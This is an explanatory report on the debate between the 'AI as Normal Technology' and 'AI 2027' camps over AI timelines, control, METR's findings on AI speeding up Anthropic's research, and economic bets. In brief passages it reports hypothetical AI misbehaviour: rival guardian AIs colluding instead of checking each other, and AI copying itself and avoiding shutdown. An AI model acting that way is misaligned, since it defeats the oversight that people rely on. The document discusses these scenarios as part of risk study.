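The two sides disagreed about whether people can keep AI in check without aligning it. Narayanan and Kapoor gave the example of phishing, in which criminals use fake messages to steal passwords. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether its user is a marketer or a thief, so they would rely on spam filters, safer browsers and staff training.

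Alexander and his colleagues thought this would work against ordinary criminals but not against a superintelligence. They borrowed a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides threats into Mossad (Israel's foreign intelligence service) and everyone else, whom a good password will stop. Spy agencies need strong security too, but they also have to make sure their own agents are loyal, which is the equivalent of alignment. The AI Futures Project favors control mainly to gain time while AI is still near human level. Alexander and his colleagues also warned that a defender's AI might itself be misaligned. In the worst ending of "AI 2027", the American and Chinese systems that should be guarding against each other make a deal instead.

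How well control works depends largely on how capable AI becomes. Audits and restricted access could be enough if AI never does much better than people with good tools.

The fifth dispute concerned what Narayanan and Kapoor call "speculative" risks, whose true probability might be zero and which further research could clarify. They put catastrophic misalignment in this class, along with the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a 10% estimate for nuclear war is different because it mostly reflects events that nobody can foresee.

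The AI Futures Project found this distinction incoherent. It argued that forecasters make judgments from incomplete knowledge in both cases, and that they disagree about nuclear war too. A quarter of forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16%, and another quarter put it above 40%. The reply also cited a 3 March 2020 article in which Tyler Cowen contrasted people who extrapolated the spread of COVID-19 with people who trusted that most alarming trends fade. Those who waited for certainty acted too late.

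The alarm over COVID-19 proved right, but the reply acknowledged false alarms too, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. The reply also assumed that Narayanan and Kapoor wanted governments to neglect speculative risks, although they had asked for more research on them. They objected instead to using unreliable probabilities to justify restricting people's freedom.

An invented example shows where the two sides part. Suppose a policy costs $10 billion and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion. It is worth the money if the chance of the catastrophe is above

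$10 billion / $100 trillion = 0.01%.

If expert estimates run from 0.001% to 10%, the policy could be a waste of money or worth far more than it costs. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that such estimates cannot guide policy. But the AI Futures Project could point out that a government that rejects the policy to save money is also acting as if the probability were below 0.01%.

The last dispute was about how early to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no date for the end of the period they describe, but they compared the present to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have planned for factories but could not have predicted electricity. Alexander and his colleagues guessed that this meant a delay of 50 to 100 years. They argued that people should start preparing now even if the delay is that long, just as earlier generations should have prescribed fewer antibiotics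 and built more homes. These examples are a little too convenient, because the remedies are now well understood, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone yet knows what to prepare for.

The reply ended with smaller complaints. Narayanan and Kapoor had asked for more research on the risks of normal technology, such as bias and job losses. According to the AI Futures Project, papers on such topics already outnumbered those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. But the project endorsed many of their policies, including whistleblower protection, and called the two men "maybe 75% allies".

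### What each side granted in the debates

Kapoor and Lifland debated in May 2025 at an event held by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. According to dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Lifland granted that Kapoor's slow path was plausible, though he thought it less likely than his own. Both said AGI would not come overnight, and both wanted companies to reveal more about what their models can do and governments to be better prepared for job losses. Kapoor expected people to have lasting work monitoring AI, but Lifland thought AI would soon do the monitoring better.

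Kokotajlo and Narayanan discussed their disagreement further on the Limitless Podcast in June 2025. Kokotajlo asked for a rival scenario, and Narayanan answered that the world of 2027 would look more or less like that of 2025. Kokotajlo said he expected the same. In "AI 2027", the major advances of 2027 happen inside the AI companies, and the economy changes only in 2028. An ordinary-looking economy at the end of 2027 would therefore be little evidence for either side.

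Kokotajlo and Narayanan disagreed about how fast superintelligence could change the economy. Kokotajlo estimated that SpaceX works about five times as fast as Boeing. He expected superintelligent managers to beat SpaceX by a similar margin and thought they could transform the economy in about a year. Narayanan, like Newman, argued that bottlenecks would limit the gains, as when a faster surgeon does not make the whole hospital faster.

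Kokotajlo agreed that capability and power are separate in principle, but he expected AI companies to persuade the government that it had to give AI more power to keep up with China. He compared superintelligence to an alien species that is slightly better than the best humans at everything and doubles its population every six months. Narayanan answered that people can choose not to treat AI like that. He said "we've already lost" if people ever give it legal authority and put it in charge of factories.

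As evidence that companies would be cautious with AI, Narayanan cited a Canadian tribunal's decision to make Air Canada pay for a customer's losses after its customer service chatbot gave the customer incorrect information. Narayanan expected such liability to force companies to develop controls before they trust AI with anything important. Kokotajlo accepted that most companies were cautious for now but expected political pressure to overwhelm them once superintelligence existed.

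Both men made concessions about timing. Narayanan said that if superintelligence arrived by the end of 2027, he would have been "massively wrong" about timelines, and that if research on controlling AI had not sped up as well, "then we're in a bad place". Kokotajlo said he would be much more optimistic if superintelligence were still about 15 years away, because safety research would have time to mature. He also conceded that AI might never automate its own research and that the current wave could fade, leaving useful apps, though he was not counting on it.

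Like Marcus, Narayanan worried that "AI 2027" could help cause the arms race it describes. Kokotajlo called this his main concern about the scenario and the most likely reason he might regret it on his deathbed. He had published it anyway because AI companies were already aiming for superintelligence, and he hoped publicity would make people resist.

### The authors' guide to their thesis

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor renamed their newsletter AI as Normal Technology and published a guide to the essay. They explained that "normal" had never meant mundane or predictable. The forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* objects that the word does not suit a view that seems to allow for something like AGI within a few decades. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but would not have shown what they were arguing against.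 They also rejected the label "AI skeptics".

Narayanan and Kapoor reduced the thesis of "AI as Normal Technology" to the claim that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, so society has many opportunities to shape the results after a company has built a model. Many readers had turned to the essay after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them in August 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor called this a mistake, because the thesis does not predict that AI will stop improving. They added that a breakthrough should not count against the thesis either.

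In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that better models will not remove the obstacles that slow AI's spread through the economy. They also argued that people can control AI without aligning it. They pointed out that a reader can consistently accept the economic claim and reject the safety claim, or the reverse.

In response to evidence for rapid adoption, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished deployment from diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new feature overnight, but they may not use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. A popular chart showed ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, faster than Instagram or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the chart counted curious early users, and that ChatGPT apparently needed another year to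 reach 200 million.

Narayanan and Kapoor did not answer the AI Futures Project point by point because they thought its reply mostly did not address their arguments. The clearest case was recursive self-improvement, which Alexander considered the central issue. Narayanan and Kapoor had barely discussed it because they believe an AI cannot remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. They also thought the field was nowhere close to achieving it. In a footnote, however, they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is "more likely" if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

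Without the footnote, the thesis would be hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor called the thesis a very weak claim that many readers find almost tautological. They did not specify what would count as achieving recursive self-improvement, so people could disagree about whether it has happened.

Two months later, both teams signed *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement of what they agreed on. The argument continued in 2026. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) identified that question as whether AI is normal. In June, Kapoor and Kokotajlo appeared before an audience for The New York Times' *‘Hard Fork’ Live, Part 3*. Kapoor still argued that AI would spread like a normal technology, and Kokotajlo argued that an unprecedented acceleration was just around the corner. Narayanan and Kapoor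 had planned to finish a book-length version of their thesis in late 2026 and publish it in 2027.

### Which disagreements data could settle

Researchers could measure the speed of adoption by recording how many hours people use AI, for which tasks, and whether they check the results. The figures from August 2024 are too old to describe work in December 2026. But even perfect figures on hours would leave part of the dispute open, because brief use may have large effects. The AI Futures Project observed that people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet it has changed shopping. It also suspected that an official had taken the formula for President Trump's April 2025 tariffs from a chatbot, in which case a single conversation affected world trade. The government denied that the formula came from a chatbot.

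Radiology shows why the effects of AI should be measured separately from its use. Prospect noted in June 2025 that the Mayo Clinic used more than 250 AI models but had hired 55% more radiologists. The hiring supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI tends to change jobs before it eliminates them. The number of models is harder to reconcile with their claim that adoption is slow in high-stakes work, although some of the models may do routine tasks.

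Experiments can also show how well AI handles the messy parts of real work. Wiblin, who reviewed the evidence for acceleration in 2026, listed the gap between clean and messy tasks as one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. He described trials in which AI managers ran a real café and a shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. If such managers became reliable, one of the main obstacles to diffusion would shrink, but if they kept failing while test scores rose, Narayanan and Kapoor would have a stronger case.

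Evidence about AI research itself has shifted in favor of the AI Futures Project's view. METR's finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress fits the prediction that AI companies would be among the fastest adopters, and it makes "nowhere close" look too confident. The finding does not show that hospitals or law firms will change quickly, and 20 months after the essay appeared, it is too early to settle whether the wider economy will take decades to change.

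More data would help less to settle the disputes about speculative risk and early preparation, because the two sides also disagree about which mistake would be worse. Governments that restrict AI to a few companies will have concentrated power for nothing if superintelligence never comes. If they instead encourage open releases and superintelligence does come, nobody will be able to recall the models people have already downloaded. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to stay ready to change course is therefore much harder to follow for open releases than for most of their other policies.

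## The search for a testable disagreement, and what 2026 added

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict events, brought together people who disagreed deeply about AI risk to look for a question whose answer would change their minds. This was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents study their disagreement together instead of writing rebuttals. The institute summarized the findings in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, and Rosenberg (2025) later published them in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

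### Eight weeks of argument in 2023

The institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. For eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls.

| | Skeptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine superforecasters, two subject experts | 11 subject experts |
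| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Median chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Median chance that AI beats people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Median year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The groups barely moved toward each other. Six concerned members lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap.

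Participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. A good crux had to resolve by 2030 and move somebody's estimate for 2100 as far as possible. In one of the institute's examples, a concerned participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. If a certain event happens, which the participant thinks 20% likely, the estimate falls to 6.2%. If it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is

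0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

The average has to equal the starting estimate, because anyone who expects an answer to lower their estimate should lower it now. The institute estimated that a question like this is roughly 5% to 10% as informative as learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would worry them. The concerned group would worry less if years passed without one. Even so, the institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects, both common subjects of public bets, did not seem to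 be strong cruxes.

The table suggests why. Both groups expected extremely capable AI this century but disagreed about what would follow. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human would remain hard. The concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. No event before 2030 is likely to show which of these is the better guide to 2100.

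The percentages are now mainly of historical interest. The institute chose participants because they disagreed, and it found the concerned ones through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The participants also made their forecasts before anyone had seen the AI agents of 2025 and 2026.

### The CSET workshop and the joint statement

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, hosted a workshop for people from both camps. Thomas Larsen of "AI 2027", Sayash Kapoor of "AI as Normal Technology" and Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, spent two days looking for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none.

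Carlini drafted a statement from these and other conversations, and Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor revised it with him until it represented all their views. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It contains eleven points, five of which are forecasts. Several of the eleven depend on the term "strong AGI", which the six defined as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, just as well but faster and cheaper.

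| Shared forecast | What the signers still disputed |
|---|---|
| AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives | Whether it might stop being normal somewhat earlier |
| Strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal | Whether companies can build it in the lab or need slow feedback from the real world |
| AI will soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks | How much the scores reveal about real work |
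| AI may still fail at simple everyday tasks in 2029, and strong AGI will probably not have arrived | Whether fixing the failures will take five to ten years or much longer |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |

The other six points are mostly about policy. The signers agreed that nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not let current ones control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They wanted independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and governments with enough technical staff to follow the industry. They thought the spread of AI through the economy was generally good. They also wanted governments to watch for a secret "intelligence explosion", in which a company's AI rapidly improves itself.

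The "AI 2027" team agreed only "barely" that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, Lifland's 2035 and Larsen's 2033. When they published the scenario that April, their medians had been 2028, 2031 and 2031.

This agreement about the near term left the main dispute open because both theories predict much the same events until AI automates AI research. "AI 2027" argues that automating part of the research helps only a little, since the parts that still need people slow down the rest, and that progress speeds up sharply once AI can do all of it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same modest gains from partial automation, but they think obstacles outside the lab would still slow AI down after full automation.

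When both sides make the same forecast and it comes true, the result supports neither side over the other. Suppose each side's theory gives an event a 90% chance, and an onlooker thinks the two theories are equally likely to be right. After the event happens, the onlooker's probability for each theory is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.9), which is still 50%.

Narayanan and Kapoor did agree that the normal technology view will have failed or stopped being useful if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. This is a firmer test than their earlier footnote about recursive self-improvement, though it might not be settled until 2035.

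### The shared forecasts a year later

The evidence so far supports the forecast about benchmarks. The signers thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would beat the best humans on every capability test in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. In April 2026, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues wrote in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that AI had already mastered many prominent tests and was close to mastering several of their replacements. They attributed this partly to how developers train models. A test needs precise instructions and automatic grading, which also make it easy to train on. Many programs that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench would still not satisfy the people who maintain the software.

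The evidence on everyday reliability also fits what both sides expected. The signers had said they would not be very surprised if AI in 2029 could not reliably book a flight to Paris. Kapoor's group found that AI agents' reliability had improved much more slowly than their average accuracy. It then asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which involves forms, a privacy policy and a review. The agent succeeded but made two errors. It forgot where to find the right login details, so a person had to step in, and it invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The work cost about $1,000, with $25 spent on the app itself and most of the rest on checking whether Apple had approved it.

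The signers also agreed that in early 2029 AI would not be able to "independently discover new science". That forecast already looks wrong, more than two years before its date, at least if mathematics counts as science. Most of the mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026 needed only a single prompt, so it is hard to deny that they were independent discoveries. The signers did not define "science", and they could reply that a machine can check every step in mathematics, while a biologist has to wait for an experiment. But their forecast made no such exception, and both camps made the mistake.

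Their description of AI before strong AGI has problems too. They expected AI to be mostly a tool, unable to work by itself for long periods, yet Claude spent 11 days translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem largely on its own. They also expected partial automation to speed up AI research, "but not dramatically so". They gave no number for "dramatically", but Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" as progress at least twice as fast as the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much.

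### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The best evidence on this crux comes from METR, which had staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) put the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff interviewed around 15 employees and studied internal test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI for the work.

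METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, the same figure that Lifland and his colleagues calculated.

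The result depends on how METR did the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR also measured well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautioned that the findings might not apply to more complex real-world work, though he still considered the main result significant.

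Readers cannot check the strongest part of the case. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The redacted material includes the analysis behind METR's conclusion that there were no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

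OpenAI has published more detail about daily work but less about overall speed. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But it expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of code and experiments, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

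A second report under the same title followed in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model for users. An "intern" with a 46% success rate still needs a supervisor, but the rate had doubled in seven months, from the overall 23% that OpenAI measured in March.

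Google DeepMind's evidence pointed the other way in October, when Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed one unusually strong model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment in the organization.

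However, in an interview that The News International covered on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in Google's recent gains. He meant AI that helps to build its successors, which is a much looser definition than AI that does the research by itself. The October finding deserves more weight because it came from measurements, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining a run of successful releases. But Google had released several models since October, so both could be accurate for the periods they describe.

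### What each camp has made of the evidence

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic project. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she called the project's report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She argued that to double the overall pace, AI must be making researchers much more than twice as fast.

In a simplified version of her argument, models improve through more computing power for training and better algorithms, each of which used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles to four units a year while computing power for training still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, triple their earlier rate. Finding better algorithms takes labor and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power for experiments stays on its old path,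 algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labor, so tripling it takes nine times the labor.

Cotra's own range was four to nine times, but she raised her estimate to roughly ten times because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about 12 times, which fits, though people are not very good at judging how much faster a tool makes them.

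Her calculation also gives the other camp an argument. If researchers are getting ten times as much done and progress has only doubled, the bottlenecks that Newman described are already absorbing most of the benefit. Anthropic's code output shows a similar gap. The company's *When AI builds itself* reported in June that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025.

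Karthik Tadepalli questioned how much of the acceleration to credit to AI. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but a company also needs computing power to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, pointed out that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy more of it. He used a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

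labor^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the proportional gain. AI's share is then 55% of METR's 80%, or about 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that it is below half. A defender of METR's figure could answer that the company bought the extra computing power because AI could use it. The distinction between labor and computing power still matters for forecasts, because chips cost money and take time to build, so an acceleration that needs ever more of them is easier to slow down.

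Lifland and his "AI 2027" colleagues mostly treated METR's report as an alarm. They called for an industry-wide pause, or at least a substantial slowdown, followed by an international agreement. They do not think companies are on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and they think China could probably steal the recipe for one. Mowshowitz found the surprise at the result more puzzling than the result itself, and noted that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. He also explained that outsiders could have missed the change because, on public models alone, a skeptic could argue that progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. METR's data on unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend.

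Skeptics had made their main arguments before METR published. In late September the futurist and novelist Naam (2026) gave a skeptical account of recursive self-improvement in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*. That month Anthropic released a chart showing how many of its research tasks AI handled at different levels of automation, and Narayanan replied that the chart did not imply an intelligence explosion was near. He distinguished between delegating tasks, automating them, automating a whole process and making faster progress, and wrote that faster progress is still not recursive self-improvement.

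He offered software as a precedent. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they release software only moderately faster, they still need engineers, and the benefits to users remain unclear. He also worried that researchers using similar models would converge on similar ideas. He expected people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify, and he predicted that even complete automation of the tasks in most cognitive jobs would bring no sudden change.

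Google's October finding fits this account closely, but METR's does not. METR measured faster progress at Anthropic, one of the things Narayanan had warned against inferring from automation. His camp can still discount the measurement because its index consists of benchmarks, which he and Kapoor consider a poor guide to real work, as the joint statement records. That objection is harder to make now that AI does some AI research well, since that research is real work.

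Narayanan is closer to the risk writers on what to do. He thinks people could lose control if AI development becomes a closed loop without human oversight, and he would rather regulate that loop than set limits on computing power.

Both camps had also agreed that information about rapid improvement should reach the public quickly, and Anthropic's record on this is mixed. It gave METR unusually broad access. But its public risk report in August put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2", while *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version conceded it might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but said those models might already have crossed the company's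 early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that the threshold for dramatic acceleration had been met. It said it had relied more on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress than on what it had observed from current models.

### The promised metrics

The six signers ended their statement by promising to work on metrics that could distinguish the two futures before either arrives. They do not appear to have published such a set of metrics. The closest effort is CRUX, the project that ran the App Store experiment. Its 17 founding researchers have differing expectations about AI and include Kapoor, Narayanan and Newman, but none of the "AI 2027" authors. CRUX tests whether AI can finish long, messy tasks, including AI research. This would help measure the gap between benchmarks and real work, but to test their disagreement,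 the camps would also have to say in advance which results they expect.

The two sides have come closer to a testable disagreement separately than they did at the workshop. In November 2025 both thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later, Lifland and his colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, while Narayanan expects no discontinuity even when AI does every task that people can specify. So as AI automates a larger share of research tasks, Lifland's group expects the speed of progress to climb steeply, and Narayanan expects the remaining human work to hold it back.

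An outside group could track both quantities, but it would need the companies' data on unreleased models, as METR did. Better access would not solve every problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update on public models, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

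## Wagers on jobs and growth, 2025 and 2026

In February 2026, deBoer offered Alexander a bet that relied entirely on published economic figures. Anyone can look up figures such as the unemployment rate, whereas METR could measure Anthropic's progress only because the company gave METR's staff access. DeBoer and Alexander had already argued in 2024 about whether it is suspicious to think that one lives at a turning point in history.

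### DeBoer's argument from 300,000 years

Since Copernicus, astronomers have distrusted theories that put the Earth in a special place. DeBoer, in *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, extended this distrust to time. His example was the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years, and deBoer gave them another 50,000. If Harari lives to 100, his lifetime covers

100 / 300,000 ≈ 0.033%

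of that span. (DeBoer wrote 0.33%, a slip that Alexander noticed.) It would be a remarkable coincidence if the event that remakes civilization fell within it. DeBoer accepted that somebody could live at a special time, but he wanted extraordinary evidence, because people naturally overrate their own era. He named Alexander, Yudkowsky, Cowen and Musk among those who routinely forget this.

The 0.033% is only a starting estimate. Moving from 1 in 3,000 to even odds takes evidence that is about 3,000 times as likely if a turning point is coming as if it is not. A physicist at Los Alamos in 1944 could have used deBoer's arithmetic to conclude that nuclear weapons would almost certainly not arrive in her lifetime, but her knowledge of the project's progress would have outweighed that estimate.

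The starting estimate also depends on which people it includes. About 7% of all the people ever born are alive today. Someone who starts from 7% needs evidence only about 13 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false to reach even odds. Including everyone born in the next 50,000 years brings the share back down to about 0.1%, if births continue at the present rate.

In *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, published on Astral Codex Ten in September 2024, Scott Alexander denied having misunderstood the principle and based part of his case on the pace of technological change. He has since written that people discovered more technology between 2025 and 2026 than in the century from 4100 to 4000 BC. If inventions cause turning points, a year in the present is much more likely to contain one than a year in the Stone Age.

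DeBoer replied in *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe* that by this reasoning, people in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s had just as much reason to think their times were extraordinary. People in the 1810s would have been right, because they were living through the Industrial Revolution. But deBoer has a point, because many generations have thought their own era was the most important, and at most one of them can be right.

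Alexander takes the coincidence of living just before a singularity, the moment when AI transforms everything, more seriously than this exchange suggests. In a June 2026 list of his opinions, he gave a 66% chance that the singularity is closely connected with the universe being a simulation. He reasons that advanced civilizations would most want to simulate the turning point of history, so people who find themselves near it should suspect that they live in a simulation. DeBoer also finds the timing odd, but he concludes that the singularity is probably not coming.

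### Seventeen conditions for a normal economy

No bet can test a claim about 300,000 years, so deBoer offered to bet $5,000 that the US economy would still be "normal" three years later, on 14 February 2029. Kling's *AI and the Economy* quotes him as saying he chose economic measures because terms like AGI have no scientific definition and "let people move the goalposts endlessly". DeBoer argued that if AI were about to revolutionize everything, the economic figures should show massive disruption.

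Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists the 17 conditions. DeBoer would lose if any of them failed. A companion market, *Will the US economy still be "normal"*, let people trade on each condition separately with play money. The right-hand column gives the companion market's prices from early 2026.

| Subject | Condition | Chance that it holds |
|---|---|---|
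| Jobs | Unemployment is at most 18% | 89% |
| Jobs | At least 68% of people aged 25–54 are working or looking for work | 87% |
| Jobs | No single official occupational category has lost half its jobs | 71% |
| Output | GDP is between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level, after inflation | 86% |
| Output | Labor productivity has grown by at most 8% in any year and 20% over three years | 78% |
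| Prices | The S&P 500 share index is between 60% below and 225% above its starting level | 87% |
| Prices | Inflation has averaged between −2% and 18% a year | 89% |
| Companies | The median profit margin in the Fortune 500 is between 2% and 35% | 88% |
| Companies | The five largest companies make up at most 65% of the S&P 500's value | 91% |
| White-collar work | Jobs in professional and business services are down by at most 35% | 87% |
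| White-collar work | Jobs for software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers, taken together, are down by at most 45% | 85% |
| White-collar work | The median wage in computing and mathematics is down by at most 60%, after inflation | 92% |
| White-collar work | Graduates earn at least 30% more than people who only finished high school | 87% |
| Inequality | The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (equal) to 1, is below 0.60 | 92% |
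| Inequality | The top 1% receive less than 35% of income | 85% |
| Inequality | The top 0.1% own less than 30% of wealth | 87% |
| Inequality | Median household income has fallen by at most 40% relative to the mean | 89% |

Most of these limits are beyond anything living Americans have experienced. Official unemployment peaked at 10% after the 2008 financial crisis and just under 15% in April 2020, and it last exceeded 18% in the 1930s. GDP fell by about a quarter in the Great Depression. A 35% rise in GDP over three years would require growth of 10.5% a year.

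The productivity limit is tighter, but growth is still far below it. TBPN Digest's interview summary *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026) puts productivity growth at 2.7% for 2025, nearly double the previous decade's average of 1.4%. Three more years at that rate would total about 8%, compared with deBoer's limit of 20%.

DeBoer was cautious about the 2025 figure and noted that companies have a motive to blame AI for layoffs caused by bad planning. He argued mainly from precedent, noting that the internet and the smartphone reshaped culture, yet American productivity and GDP now grow about as fast as in the mid-1990s. He also recalled a talk at his school in 1998, when a distinguished geneticist predicted that, thanks to the Human Genome Project, nobody would work as a doctor a decade later.

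The comparison with the internet gives a reason to doubt his choice of measures. If a technology can change how almost everyone lives without affecting the growth rate, then ordinary growth in 2029 will not show that AI has changed little.

### Alexander's answer and his timelines

Alexander declined the three-year bet but offered a longer one. Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* quotes his answer. His median for AGI was "more like early 2030s", and effects this profound might take a few years longer. He wrote, "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game." The two do not seem to have agreed on terms since.

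In the interview on 18 February, deBoer called this a motte-and-bailey, saying that AI's promoters predict an apocalypse within a few years and then retreat to a longer period when asked to bet. According to TBPN Digest, he cited a claim by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, that half of all jobs would disappear within a couple of years. DeBoer said 18% unemployment was "not an extravagant figure" for anyone who believed such things.

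Amodei's best-known forecast is milder. He told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%. If unemployment reached 17%, Amodei would have been right and deBoer would still have met his unemployment condition. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, a better target, said in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest.

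The charge fits Alexander only if he made the bold claim himself. In *My AI Opinions*, the June 2026 list on Astral Codex Ten, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He also estimates a "diffusion gap", the time from AGI's arrival until AI actually does half of those jobs. He puts the chance of a gap under three years at 25%, and under ten years at 50%.

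Alexander based the ten-year figure on the personal computer, which took about 20 years to reach most of the jobs where it was invaluable. AI has so far spread faster, and an AGI could install itself and train the staff. Regulation was his main reason for expecting a longer gap, though he noted that it has delayed even Waymo by only about five years.

One of his readers multiplied the two 25% figures:

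0.25 × 0.25 = 1/16, or about 6%.

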